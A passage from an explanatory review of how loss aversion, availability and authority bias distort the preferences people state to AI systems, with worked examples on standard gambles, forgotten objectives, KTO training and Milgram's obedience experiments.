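These figures allow a rough estimate of λ without any gambles. If a chooser treats the mug as a gain worth $3.12, an owner who treats giving it up as a loss should ask λ times as much, which puts λ at about 2.3. A buyer who treated her payment as a loss should have offered $3.12 divided by 2.3, or about $1.37. Buyers offered more than twice that, so they don't seem to have treated the payment as a loss.

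It is unclear how much of the gap survives better procedures. Plott and Zeiler reported in 2005 that it disappeared for mugs when participants were anonymous, learned how the pricing mechanism worked and practiced using it. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden repeated their procedure in 2011 and also found no gap for mugs, but found one for lottery tickets.

For an AI system that has to put a price on something, the choice of question can settle what it does. Suppose a home-energy system can switch off a family's heating for an hour when electricity is expensive, which saves £3. Asked what they would accept for the interruption, the family say £5. Asked what they would pay to prevent it, they say £2. With the first answer the system never interrupts the heating, and with the second it always does. (Who is entitled to the heating in the first place matters too, and no experiment with mugs will settle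 that.)

### How large is loss aversion?

Three large analyses disagree about the size of λ. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the 2021 paper, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. That interval excludes both 1, which would mean no loss aversion, and the traditional 2.25. The meta-analysis left out studies of the gap between buying and selling prices because most of the researchers who ran them had not set out to estimate λ. Most of the evidence therefore concerns money.

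Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*, found an average λ of only 1.31. They limited their analysis to published experiments that used gambles with both gains and losses and whose raw data they could get, which left 19 estimates from 17 articles. They fitted the same model to every dataset instead of using the original estimates. If value is otherwise proportional to money, a person with their average λ would need a prize of £131 to risk £100 on a coin toss, while a person with Brown and colleagues' average would need £196.

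Chapman and colleagues measured λ for each person in surveys of 3,000 US adults. They classed 47% to 57% as loss tolerant, depending on the survey and the number of questions. In comparable surveys of University of Pittsburgh students, they classed 16% to 32% as loss tolerant. Before publishing, they asked 87 economists to predict how many people would accept the coin toss for +$10 or −$12. The economists predicted 31% for the students, close to the true figure of 28%, but 30% for the general public, half the true figure of 60%. Only 10% of the economists said they would accept the toss themselves.

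| Source | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, 1992 | 25 graduate students, hypothetical gambles | Median λ of 2.25 |
| Brown and colleagues | 607 estimates from 150 articles | Mean λ of 1.955 |
| Walasek and colleagues | 19 estimates, refitted from raw data | Mean λ of 1.31 |
| Chapman and colleagues | 3,000 US adults, real stakes | About half with λ below 1 |

The economist Colin Camerer co-wrote both the meta-analysis that found a loss aversion coefficient of 1.955 and the survey that found widespread loss tolerance, so the two findings don't come from rival groups of researchers.

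### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from whether studies use the mean or the median. Brown and colleagues had both for individual λs in 85 cases. The means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71. A few very high values pull up a mean, and λ can't go below zero to offset them.

Loss aversion also varies with who is surveyed. Chapman and colleagues gave students and the public nearly identical surveys, and 28% of students accepted a bet that 60% of the public accepted. The survey method can't easily explain that gap. Loss aversion also rose with cognitive ability. Members of the public who scored in the top third on a short reasoning test accepted 35% of the gambles that lose money on average, while those in the bottom third accepted 60%. Research done largely on university students would therefore overstate how loss averse people are in general.

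Brown and colleagues found the opposite in their 2021 version, where studies of the general population reported higher values of λ than studies of students. But those studies also differed in other ways, so Chapman and colleagues' comparison, which kept the procedure almost constant, is more convincing.

They argue that the conflict arises because many designs can't detect loss tolerance. A participant can reveal a λ well below 1 only by accepting a gamble that loses money on average, and some studies never offer such a gamble. They cite a 2011 general-population study that used 56 lotteries, none of which lost money on average, and reported a median λ of 2.38.

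The range of amounts on offer also affects people's choices. If the gains in an experiment go up to $40 and the losses up to $20, a $20 loss is the worst possible outcome, while a $20 gain is middling. In 2015 Walasek and Stewart reported that changing these ranges could make loss aversion disappear or even reverse. André and De Langhe disputed this in 2020. *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains*, a reply to them, maintains that the range affects which gambles people accept and concludes that estimates of λ are not a reliable measure of loss aversion. *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2013) had already given a similar warning that small changes in how an experimenter frames the task can eliminate the effect.

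Range effects could also have inflated loss tolerance in the US surveys. Chapman and colleagues used an adaptive method that chooses each question based on earlier answers, so it offers large losses mainly to people who have already accepted smaller ones, and those people may come to see large losses as normal. However, when everybody answered the same fixed lists of choices, the researchers still classed 42% or 54% of the public as loss tolerant, depending on the format. Participants were also losing points the survey had just given them, which may not feel like a loss. But a model in which people count those points as part of every outcome predicted 59% of choices in the longer set of questions, compared with 74% for the standard model.

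Publication bias is probably a smaller factor. Brown and colleagues found that λ was about 0.27 lower in unpublished papers than in published ones, which would put the unpublished estimates near 1.7, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Together, all the study characteristics they recorded explained only 14.4% of the variation between estimates.

A λ of about 2 is a fair summary of the published estimates, but a developer shouldn't assume it for a particular user. Measuring that user's λ once isn't enough either. When Chapman and colleagues retested people about six months later, the correlation between the two estimates was 0.38, and 71% of those first classed as loss tolerant were classed that way again.

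### The case against a general bias

Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, made the broader argument that social scientists had kept believing in loss aversion despite contrary evidence, and that whether losses or gains matter more depends on the context. Gal went further in Scientific American's *Why the Most Important Idea in Behavioral Decision-Making Is a Fallacy*, denying that people have any general tendency to avoid losses more vigorously than they pursue gains. According to Gal, price increases don't affect consumers' behavior more than price cuts do, and warning people what they will lose is no more persuasive than telling them what they will gain. His point about persuasion fits the very weak evidence for goal framing.

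In their reply, *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, Simonson and Kivetz (2018) called Gal and Rucker's conclusion overstated but the overall message worthwhile. They thought Gal and Rucker had underplayed some of the strongest evidence for loss aversion, which is that people often turn down risky bets with very favourable odds. *Don't panic. Loss aversion does exist* (2018), a post on an economics blog, agreed with much of the academic paper, which claims only that losses don't always loom larger than gains, but with almost nothing in the magazine article.

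So the critics have weakened the evidence from mug experiments and from sticking with the status quo more than the evidence from gambles. Collins also considers risky bets the better evidence, though he adds that loss aversion tends to appear in them only when the stakes are material. This matters for utility elicitation because the standard gamble is a risky choice, often with high stakes.

### How loss aversion distorts a standard gamble

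The standard gamble sets the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0, and takes the probability p at which a person is indifferent as her utility for the certain outcome. Suppose that she is loss averse and takes the certain outcome as her reference point, which is natural when the question presents it as something she can have for sure. Let its true utility be u. Winning the gamble is then a gain of 1 − u, and losing it is a loss of u, which she weighs λ times as heavily. She is indifferent when the two sides balance:

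p × (1 − u) = (1 − p) × λu

Solving for p gives

p = λu / (1 − u + λu).

With u = 0.70 and λ = 2, p = 1.40 / (0.30 + 1.40), or about 0.82, so the analyst records 0.82 for an outcome whose true utility is 0.70. Health economists use standard gambles to value states of illness, and one who made this error would conclude that a complete cure adds only 0.18 to utility when it really adds 0.30.

| True utility | Stated utility, λ = 0.5 | Stated utility, λ = 1.31 | Stated utility, λ = 2 |
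|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Two people who both value the outcome at 0.70 can state utilities of 0.54 and 0.82 because one is loss tolerant and the other loss averse. A developer looking at their answers would think they disagreed about the outcome itself.

The commuter from the first section was indifferent at p = 0.9 between arriving half an hour late and taking a gamble that risked missing her meeting. If her λ is 2 and she took the late arrival as her reference point, her true utility for being late is about 0.82. The assistant, which uses 0.9 for that utility, abandons the fast road as soon as the chance of a closure exceeds 10%. Based on her true utility, it should keep using that road until the chance reaches about 18%.

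The formula assumes, among other things, that value is linear apart from the change of slope at the reference point, so that a gain or loss counts in proportion to the difference in utility. It also assumes that she takes the probabilities at face value. Relaxing the second assumption can make the distortion worse. With the probability weights that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, the stated utility in the example would rise from 0.82 to about 0.91.

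The result also depends on the reference point. If she counts from the best outcome, every other outcome is a loss, so λ cancels out and she states 0.70. She also states 0.70 if she counts from the worst outcome, because every other outcome is then a gain. A small change in how the question introduces the options might change her reference point, and no one could tell from her answer. Calling 0.70 the "true" utility assumes that the extra weight on losses is a mistake and not something she values, which is open to dispute.

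### Small bets and large stakes

Suppose an investment assistant asks its user whether she would accept a coin toss that would win her $110 or lose her $100, and she says no. An economist using expected utility theory might explain her refusal by the curvature of her utility function, meaning that each extra dollar is worth a little less to her than the one before. Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that this explanation leads to absurd results.

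If she refuses the bet, the next $110 adds no more to her utility than the last $100 did. Since each dollar is worth less than the one before, a dollar at the top of that $210 range is worth at most ten elevenths of a dollar at the bottom. If she would refuse the bet at any level of wealth, the same is true of each further $210. A dollar is then worth at most 39% of what it was once she is $2,100 richer, and less than a ten-thousandth once she is $21,000 richer. Further winnings add almost nothing, and Rabin proved that such a person would refuse a coin toss that might lose her $1,000 however much she could win.

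Almost nobody is like that, so something else must explain why people turn down small bets. Loss aversion is the usual candidate. With λ = 2 and value otherwise proportional to money, she would refuse to risk $100 to win $110, because the loss weighs as much as a $200 gain, but she would risk $1,000 to win $2,500. An assistant that fits a curved utility of wealth to her refusals of small bets would keep her out of nearly every worthwhile investment, while one that fits λ would avoid this mistake if it is right about her reference point.

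The argument also works in reverse. If the people who accepted the coin toss for +$10 or −$12 would do so at any level of wealth, and utility over wealth explained their choice, each extra dollar would have to be worth more to them than the one before. After gaining $220, they would value a dollar at least six times as highly as they did at the start, which is no more believable than Rabin's result. Their accepting the bet also means that loss aversion can't fully explain how people respond to small bets, as Chapman and colleagues point out.

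### Prospect theory as a training objective

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO* (short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), built a version of the value function into the training of language models. They wanted to train on simple verdicts, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. The main alternative at the time, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model of RLHF but still needs annotators to compare pairs of answers.

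KTO defines the reward r of an answer as the logarithm of how much more likely the model has become to give that answer than it was before this stage of training. The reference point z is the average of that change over all the answers the model might give. Training then tries to raise the following values, in which σ is the logistic function (the S-shaped curve in the Bradley–Terry model):

- for an answer marked desirable, λ_D × σ(β × (r − z))
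- for an answer marked undesirable, λ_U × σ(β × (z − r))

Value rises when the model makes desirable answers more likely relative to the reference point and undesirable ones less likely. The original function's exponent of 0.88 made the calculations unstable, so a logistic curve replaces it. Like the original function, this curve flattens in both directions. The parameter β controls how quickly it flattens and does not measure how reliably annotators choose.

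KTO replaces the single λ with two weights, λ_D and λ_U, which the developer sets. If the developer sets them equal, good and bad answers get the same weight. KTO uses the shape of the value function, but neither weight is an estimate of the annotators' loss aversion. If an annotator gives an answer a thumbs-down because she is comparing it with an unusually good one she has just read, KTO treats that verdict like any other thumbs-down.

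Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO matched or exceeded DPO in models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, and could match it with up to 90% fewer examples of good answers. They also proved that DPO belongs to a family of objectives with some features of prospect theory, and suggested that this partly explains its success. The evidence for that explanation is weaker. They compared two methods in the family with two outside it, and the difference was statistically significant only in models with at least 13 billion parameters. The four methods differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that loss aversion was responsible. Ethayarajh and colleagues concluded that no objective in the family is best in every setting.

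Later work supports that caution. When Meng, Xia and Chen introduced a rival method, SimPO, in 2024, they tested KTO and DPO in four set-ups. KTO scored below DPO in all four on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where a language model judges the answers. They had an interest in the outcome, though chiefly in SimPO doing well. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) extends KTO to image generators, and *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factual. The practical advantage they cite is that KTO works well when good and bad examples are unequal in number.

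## Availability and forgotten objectives

Framing and loss aversion distort what people say about outcomes presented to them. People who write a goal from scratch have to think of the outcomes themselves, and some come to mind more easily than others.

People who judge by availability, or how easily examples come to mind, don't have to recall any examples, as Tversky and Kahneman pointed out in *Availability* (1973). In one of their experiments, students had seven seconds to estimate how many members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could name in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the estimates correlated at 0.93 with the number people named when they tried.

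Ease of recall is usually a good guide to frequency, because people remember common things more easily than rare ones. It misleads when something other than frequency makes examples memorable. Tversky and Kahneman played students a list of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of the 99 students who judged which sex had more names, 80 wrongly chose the one with the famous names. Students in a separate group recalled an average of 12.3 of the famous names and 8.4 of the others.

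### Ease of recall and content of recall

The students might have judged by how easily the names came to mind or by how many they could recall. Either method would have given the same wrong answer. A developer would want to know which one people use, because if they judge by ease, asking them for more examples can backfire as the later ones become harder to find.

Schwarz and colleagues separated the two explanations in 1991 by asking people to describe either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively, and then to rate their own assertiveness. Twelve examples are harder to recall than six. People who described twelve rated themselves at 5.2 on a ten-point scale, compared with 6.3 for people who described six, even though they had produced twice as much evidence of assertiveness. In another experiment, participants who could blame background music for their difficulty relied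 on what they had recalled instead of how hard it was to recall.

In 2018 Weingarten and Hutchinson pooled 263 studies that compared listing few examples with listing many and found a medium-sized effect, though publication bias might account for up to a third of it. The feeling of ease explained only a third to a half of the effect in standard versions of the experiment. Even so, an annotator who has to list ten ways a chatbot's answer could do harm may judge the answer safer than an annotator who has to list three.

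### Poor recall or a skewed sample?

People can also reach a wrong estimate by reasoning sensibly from a misleading sample. This may have happened in the best-known availability experiment. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of the letters K, L, N, R and V appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people favoured first place for most of them. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that words are easier to search for by their first letter. However, only eight consonants are more common in third place, and all five test letters were among them. Someone who correctly noticed that most consonants are more common in first place, and applied that rule, would have been wrong about every letter in the test. When Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer ran similar tests in German in 1998 with a wider range of letters,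 people's estimates followed the true frequencies better than they followed availability.

The objection also applies to research on causes of death. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) asked students and members of the League of Women Voters how often people die of each of 41 causes. Participants overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. Anyone who is unsure and keeps their guesses near the middle will produce that pattern, so it needs no special explanation. A more telling pattern is that, among causes that kill about the same number of people, participants consistently overestimated some and underestimated others. They judged homicide to be about as common as fatal strokes, which killed roughly ten times as many people.

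Homicides may be easier to remember than strokes, but newspapers also report far more of them. Lichtenstein and colleagues listed disproportionate exposure as a possible source of the errors, along with memorability and ease of imagining. They also found that participants couldn't correct for these influences even when told to avoid them. This fits either account, because readers can't correct for a newspaper's selection without knowing how selective it was. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser tried to identify the cause in 2005, but two explanations predicted people's judgments of risk almost equally well. One is that people count the cases they can recall among their own acquaintances. The other is that people have a roughly accurate sense of frequency that drifts towards the average.

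A skewed sample can't explain every error, though, because the students who misjudged the list of names had heard the whole list. Tversky and Kahneman also showed people two grids of crosses, one with three rows of eight and the other with nine rows of two, and asked which had more paths from top to bottom that pass through one cross in each row. Both have 512, since 8³ = 2⁹. Of 54 people, 46 thought the first grid had more, presumably because its paths are shorter and easier to see. So news coverage probably explains much of the error about causes of death, but the bias also occurs when people have all the information they need.

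### How a vivid outcome enters a utility

Suppose a tenant asks an AI assistant to find her a flat. A burglary next door has led her to believe that her yearly chance of being burgled is 10%, when it is 1%. A burglary would cost her £3,000, so she says she would pay £300 a year more for a flat that nobody could break into, although at the true risk that protection is worth £30 a year.

If the assistant has the correct crime figures and assumes that she does too, it will attribute the whole £300 to her values. It will conclude that she would pay £30,000 to avoid a burglary, since 1% of £30,000 is £300. It will then spend up to £300 of her money a year for each percentage point of risk it can remove. The error was only in her beliefs, but the assistant has recorded it as a value, so better crime statistics won't correct it.

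### Objectives that people leave out

Availability can also lead people to leave an objective out of a goal because it doesn't come to mind. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in choosing a degree programme. The students then ticked the relevant items on a master list of about 30 objectives and marked those they had already written down. In the first study, 62 students ticked 13.6 objectives on average, but had thought of only 6.0 of them unaided. They had missed about four of the ten they ranked as most important.

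In a second study, 70 students ranked their top ten objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had come up with themselves. Of these students, 35% had failed to list their most important objective, and 79% had missed at least one of their top five.

Both groups had already chosen their programme. A third study followed 28 students who were looking for summer internships and had a week to think about what they wanted, with a reminder halfway through. On average, they still missed 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked. On a nine-point scale of importance, they rated the missed objectives 6.8 on average and the ones they had listed 7.4. They rated an invented objective, mentoring other employees, only 2.9, so they weren't giving everything a high mark.

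The count of missed objectives may still be too high. Bond and colleagues chose not to distinguish ends from means, and the internship list contained "enhances my resume", "improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers" and "could lead to a full-time offer from that firm". A student who wrote only the last of these might tick the other two without having forgotten anything that would change her choice. On the other hand, participants were generous in matching their own items to the list, which lowered the count. The master list may also have created some of the preferences it seemed to uncover, as any kind of elicitation may. The three researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that omissions lead to worse decisions.

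People also overlook objectives outside the laboratory. Keeney interviewed 12 executives of Seagate Software for about an hour each, prompted them with categories such as customers and shareholders, and let them revise their lists afterwards. Together they produced 39 specific objectives, but the average executive named only 14, or 36%. The group agreed that the combined list represented the company's objectives.

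### Why people miss them, and what brings them back

In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), Bond, Carlson and Keeney proposed that people think both too shallowly and too narrowly. Their evidence for narrowness is weak. They sorted the master list from each of their earlier studies into four categories, then ranked each participant's categories by how many objectives she had thought of in each. In the study with 62 students, the best-covered category averaged 2.60 objectives and the worst-covered 0.58. They reasoned that if category made no difference, the figures should have been 1.84 and 1.36. But ranking the categories after the fact guarantees a spread. If each student's six objectives had fallen at random across four equal categories, the fullest would have held about 2.8 on average and the emptiest about 0.4, a slightly wider spread than the real one.

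Their experiments on remedies are more useful. They had 295 business students list their objectives for an internship, then gave them a second chance under one of six instructions. All but the first instruction began by warning that people typically miss more than half of their significant objectives.

| Second instruction | Objectives added, on average |
|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 |
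| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 |
| Warning, then add any more under four headings | 3.56 |

The students had listed 6.39 objectives on average at first, so the most demanding instruction lengthened their lists by about three quarters. They rated the additions as highly as their original objectives. The warning may have inflated those ratings, because it told the students that the objectives people miss are just as important as the ones they list.

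In another experiment, Bond and colleagues first gave some people four sample objectives, including school reputation, school ranking and faculty reputation. These people did not list significantly more objectives of their own than people who got no help, and they later recognised more objectives that they had missed. An AI assistant that opens with "for example, do you care about price?" may narrow the answer it gets.

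People are also poor at noticing gaps in a list someone else wrote. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used a diagram that sorts the reasons a car won't start into branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, with a last branch for all other problems. Participants estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch. Those who saw the full diagram gave about 8% to "all other problems" and about 39% to three branches that were removed for another group. That second group should therefore have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put about 14% there.

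Some participants may have reasonably assumed that whoever drew the diagram had included the main causes. A user who reads an AI system's draft of her goals is likely to make the same assumption, so asking her whether anything is missing won't be much of a check. *Fault trees* also reports that a branch seemed more important when the diagram split it in two. A questionnaire that lists "safety" once but divides "convenience" into speed and ease of use may therefore lead people to give convenience more weight than they otherwise would.

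### What an optimiser does with a missing term

The tenant cares about rent, distance from work and quiet. Suppose each flat gets a score out of ten for each, and her utility is the sum of the three scores. She forgets to mention quiet, perhaps because her present flat is quiet and she never thinks about it.

| Flat | Low rent | Close to work | Quiet | True utility | Stated utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
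| A | 6 | 6 | 8 | 20 | 12 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 3 | 18 | 15 |
| C | 9 | 8 | 0 | 17 | 17 |

The assistant picks flat C, the worst of the three for her, because the stated utility ranks the flats in exactly the reverse of her true order. The reason for this reversal applies well beyond flats. Landlords can charge more for quiet, so cheap flats in good locations tend to be noisy. A system that optimises only for low rent and a good location will give up all the quiet it can, because quiet raises the rent and adds nothing to the stated utility. Better search makes this worse. If the assistant had found only A and B, it would have chosen B and she would have lost two points. Because it also found C, she loses three.

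Leaving an objective out does much more harm here than getting its weight somewhat wrong. If the tenant had mentioned quiet but given it only two thirds of its proper weight, flat A would still have won, with 17.3 points to 17 for each of the others. Omission is harmless when the options barely differ on the missing objective, or when that objective tends to improve along with the ones she stated. For example, if the cheap flats in her town were also the quiet ones, she could have found a quiet flat without listing quiet as an objective.

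### Developers as authors of goals

Davies and Roy-Stang argue in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025) that an AI team that sees some obvious harms before a launch may focus its safety goals on those and miss others. They also argue that availability may lead people to underestimate unprecedented disasters, since nobody can remember one. They suggest that organisations require developers to document several potential risks before deciding which to work on, which resembles the instruction to add at least nine objectives. The paper reviews the literature on biases and doesn't test any developers, so its prediction about AI teams is plausible but unproven.

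In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues studied how experts write reward functions for a simulated agent. The agent lives on a small grid with food in one place and water in another. It is supposed to eat as often as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The experts typically considered each situation the agent could be in and gave more reward to the ones that looked better. But a reinforcement-learning system maximises the total reward it collects over time. If not being thirsty earns a moderate reward at every step, the agent may do best by staying near the water and rarely eating. The experts also adjusted their rewards to suit the learning algorithm they were using, and such rewards could fail with a different one.

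Although the experiment didn't measure availability, it suggests that trial and error is of limited use against omissions, because it reveals only the ones that cause visible trouble during the trials. For example, a designer who sees her robot bump into a table will add a term for tables to the robot's objective.

### Questions aimed at neglected features

In a more recent approach, the robot asks about whatever its teacher seems to have neglected. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, consider a robot that learns from demonstrations how to carry a cup of coffee. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the cup's distance from a laptop and from a person. A demonstrator who concentrates on the laptop may move the cup close to the person without intending to express a preference, and the robot could wrongly learn that closeness to people is fine.

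An earlier method by the same researchers sorts features into those the demonstrator attended to, those she neglected and those irrelevant to the task. The new method keeps what the demonstrations revealed about the attended features, discards what they seemed to reveal about the neglected ones and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights close to zero. The robot then shows her pairs of movements and asks which she prefers, choosing each pair so that her answer should reduce its uncertainty most. Since nearly all the remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected features, the pairs differ mostly in those. The robot can also tell her which feature it is unsure about and ask her to concentrate on it.

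To interpret the answers, Merker and colleagues give the Bradley–Terry model a separate rationality parameter β for each feature. When the robot asks the person to concentrate on one feature, they set β to zero for the others, on the assumption that those features did not influence her choice.

In simulations, the method recovered 13.0% more reward than standard preference learning after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. Twelve people then tried it with a simulated robot, answering ten questions for each of two tasks under every condition. Discarding the misleading evidence and telling people what to concentrate on each improved the result significantly, and combining them worked better still. People found the questions easier when they knew what the robot was unsure about, but they didn't significantly prefer being told. One said she wasn't sure how much to prioritise the feature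 she was told about over the others. This is a weakness of the method, because answers about one feature in isolation can't show how it should trade off against the rest. In simulations with a single neglected feature, the version that directed people's attention improved at first and then got worse with more questions.

The experiment didn't fully test forgotten objectives, because Merker and colleagues told participants all four objectives in advance and gave the robot the correct sorting of features. In ordinary use, a language model classifies features as relevant or irrelevant. If it wrongly classifies quiet as irrelevant, the system starts with a very low estimate of quiet's importance and seldom asks about it. The system can't ask about a feature that nobody listed, so it still needs something like Bond and colleagues' master list.

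### Familiar text

Annotators who compare two finished answers don't have to recall anything, but a related bias can affect them. People tend to like what they can process easily, and psychologists call this ease fluency. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang and colleagues argued that annotators therefore favour text that sounds typical. When two answers were equally correct, they found that annotators tended to prefer the one to which a language model without preference training assigned a higher probability.

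Their model adds a term to the reward, which becomes an answer's true quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability before RLHF. If c is the weight of the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, then after ideal training an answer's new probability is proportional to

(old probability)^(1 + α/c) × exp(quality/c).

With α = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the exponent is 6. If two answers are equally good and one was twice as probable as the other before training, it is 2⁶ = 64 times as probable afterwards. A slight preference for familiar text could therefore make a model give nearly the same answer every time. Zhang and colleagues propose this as one cause of the sameness of chatbots' writing.

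Availability affects judgments of how common or likely something is, through how easily examples come to mind. The annotator is judging how good a text seems, which is affected by how easily it reads. A longer list of objectives would therefore help the tenant, but it would do little for an annotator who has both answers in front of her and prefers the one that reads more smoothly. The evidence that fluency affects preferences is also indirect, because it uses a language model's probabilities to estimate what people find familiar, and annotators may sometimes prefer typical wording because it is clearer.

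## Authority bias in stated values

People can't check everything themselves, so they rely on others who know more, and usually they should. A patient is sensible to take a cardiologist's word about her heart. Her trust becomes authority bias when it rests on the cardiologist's status rather than his knowledge.

Obedience and conformity can produce the same recorded answers. Obedience is acting against one's own judgment because someone in charge says to, while conformity is moving toward the view of peers who have no special standing but are in the majority. An annotator who marks the more cautious of two answers as better may trust the company's view of what is safe, may disagree but want to keep the job, or may have seen what the other annotators chose, and the reward model gets the same data point in each case.

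### When deference is a mistake

A commuter guesses that a new route will take 40 minutes, and her guesses are typically off by 10. A traffic engineer says 30, and his are typically off by 5. If their errors are independent and neither tends to guess high or low, the most accurate way to combine the estimates is to weight each by one over the square of its typical error. The engineer's estimate then gets four times the weight of hers, and the combined estimate is 32 minutes. If the 30 came instead from a car park attendant in a similar uniform, whose guesses are no better than hers, the two estimates would deserve equal weight and the result would be 35 minutes. If she still says 32, the three-minute difference is authority bias. Any movement toward a source with no competence is also authority bias, because that source deserves no weight.

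This calculation needs track records, which don't exist for judgments about values. If the engineer tells the commuter that an hour of her time is worth £16 and not £10, nobody can look up how often he has been right about such things. His opinion may still deserve some weight, for example if he knows that people who choose slow, cheap routes tend to regret it. But philosophers disagree about whether anyone is an expert on what is worth wanting, and the commuter is arguably the expert on what she wants.

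Researchers can detect authority bias in some cases by attributing the same view to different sources. If people's answers change when the source has a more prestigious title, and the title is irrelevant to the question, they are deferring to status. The result is harder to interpret when the title is somewhat relevant, as it often is.

### Milgram's experiments

The best-known experiments on authority are the psychologist Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience. In 1961 and 1962 he recruited members of the public, mostly men, for what they thought was a study of memory. An experimenter told each participant to give another man an electric shock for every mistake, increasing the shock in 15-volt steps up to 450 volts. The other man was an actor, and the shocks were fake. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combines the results of all 23 versions of the experiment, most of which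 had 40 participants.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Baseline: learner in the next room, crying out | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Someone else presses the switch | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Experimenter leaves the participant to continue alone | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Two experimenters give conflicting directions | 4 of 20 (20%) |
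| Two fellow participants refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Participant chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

The 65% obedience rate that many accounts give for Milgram's experiments comes from close variants of the baseline. Across the 21 versions in which going to 450 volts meant obeying, 323 of 740 participants (43.6%) obeyed. Milgram left five of the 23 versions out of his book. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) argues that the bleak lesson about human nature came from selective reporting, and cites evidence that Milgram had refined the procedure until it produced high obedience.

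Milgram's basic result has held up reasonably well. In *Replicating Milgram*, Burger (2009) repeated one version with 70 adults but stopped at 150 volts, when the learner first protests. Obedience was only slightly lower than Milgram had found. Burger had to estimate how many people would have continued to the end, based on the 79% of Milgram's participants who did so after passing 150 volts.

The most useful comparison for elicitation is between the baseline and the version in which participants chose the shock level. An AI system that inferred people's values from their baseline behaviour would conclude that most of them were willing to hurt a stranger for the sake of a memory test. When participants chose the level themselves, one in 40 went to the maximum. Behaviour in front of an authority can therefore be a very poor guide to what a person values.

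People may obey an authority without changing their values. Milgram measured how far people went in giving shocks, and many of them sweated, argued and tried to talk their way out, which suggests they still thought the shocks were wrong. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* lists several explanations of obedience that involve no trust in the experimenter's judgment, including a social norm against openly defying people in charge and the tendency to carry on with something once you have started.

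### Did participants believe in the experiment?

Alexander Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, argue that Milgram's participants continued giving shocks because they identified with the scientific project and came to think that continuing was right, not because they were blindly following orders. They point out that participants tended to go along when the experimenter said that the experiment required it, but typically refused when he told them that they had no other choice. (Nick Haslam, who co-wrote *Meta-Milgram*, is a different researcher.)

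That pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experimenter gave the prompts in a fixed sequence with the direct order last, so only people who had already balked several times heard it. *Shock Treatment* (Haslam, Reicher and Millard, 2015) has the same weakness. In that study, 14 professional actors played characters they had developed in five restaged versions of the experiment. Nearly all refused after the direct order, and those who identified more with the experimenter than with the learner gave stronger shocks. In a better test, Haslam, Reicher and Birney (2014) gave different prompts to different people in an online task. Appeals to science kept people going longer than orders did.

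Haslam and Reicher also cite the version Milgram ran in a shabby office in Bridgeport, where obedience was 47.5%, compared with 65% for the same procedure at Yale. They take this as a sign that people in Bridgeport identified less with the science. But Milgram had also repeated the procedure at Yale with different actors, and obedience was 50%. *Meta-Milgram* found eight factors with a detectable influence on obedience, including the experimenter's legitimacy but not the prestige of the setting.

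Participants' explanations partly support the rereading. In an analysis of interviews that Milgram's team held after the experiment, 11 of 46 people volunteered that they had continued because they believed the experiment was important, though they may have said this to excuse themselves.

If Haslam and Reicher are right, the problem for elicitation is worse than obedience alone would suggest. Someone who complies grudgingly may admit her disagreement to a researcher in private, but privacy or anonymity will not change the answer of someone who has come to believe in the project.

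### The same content from a different source

The clearest evidence of authority bias comes from experiments that change only the named source. In a field experiment published in 2022, Huber and colleagues invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known research associate. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the associate's. A well-known name can be fair evidence of quality when a reviewer can't check every step, but that seems unlikely to explain all of a 42-point gap among specialists who had the whole paper.

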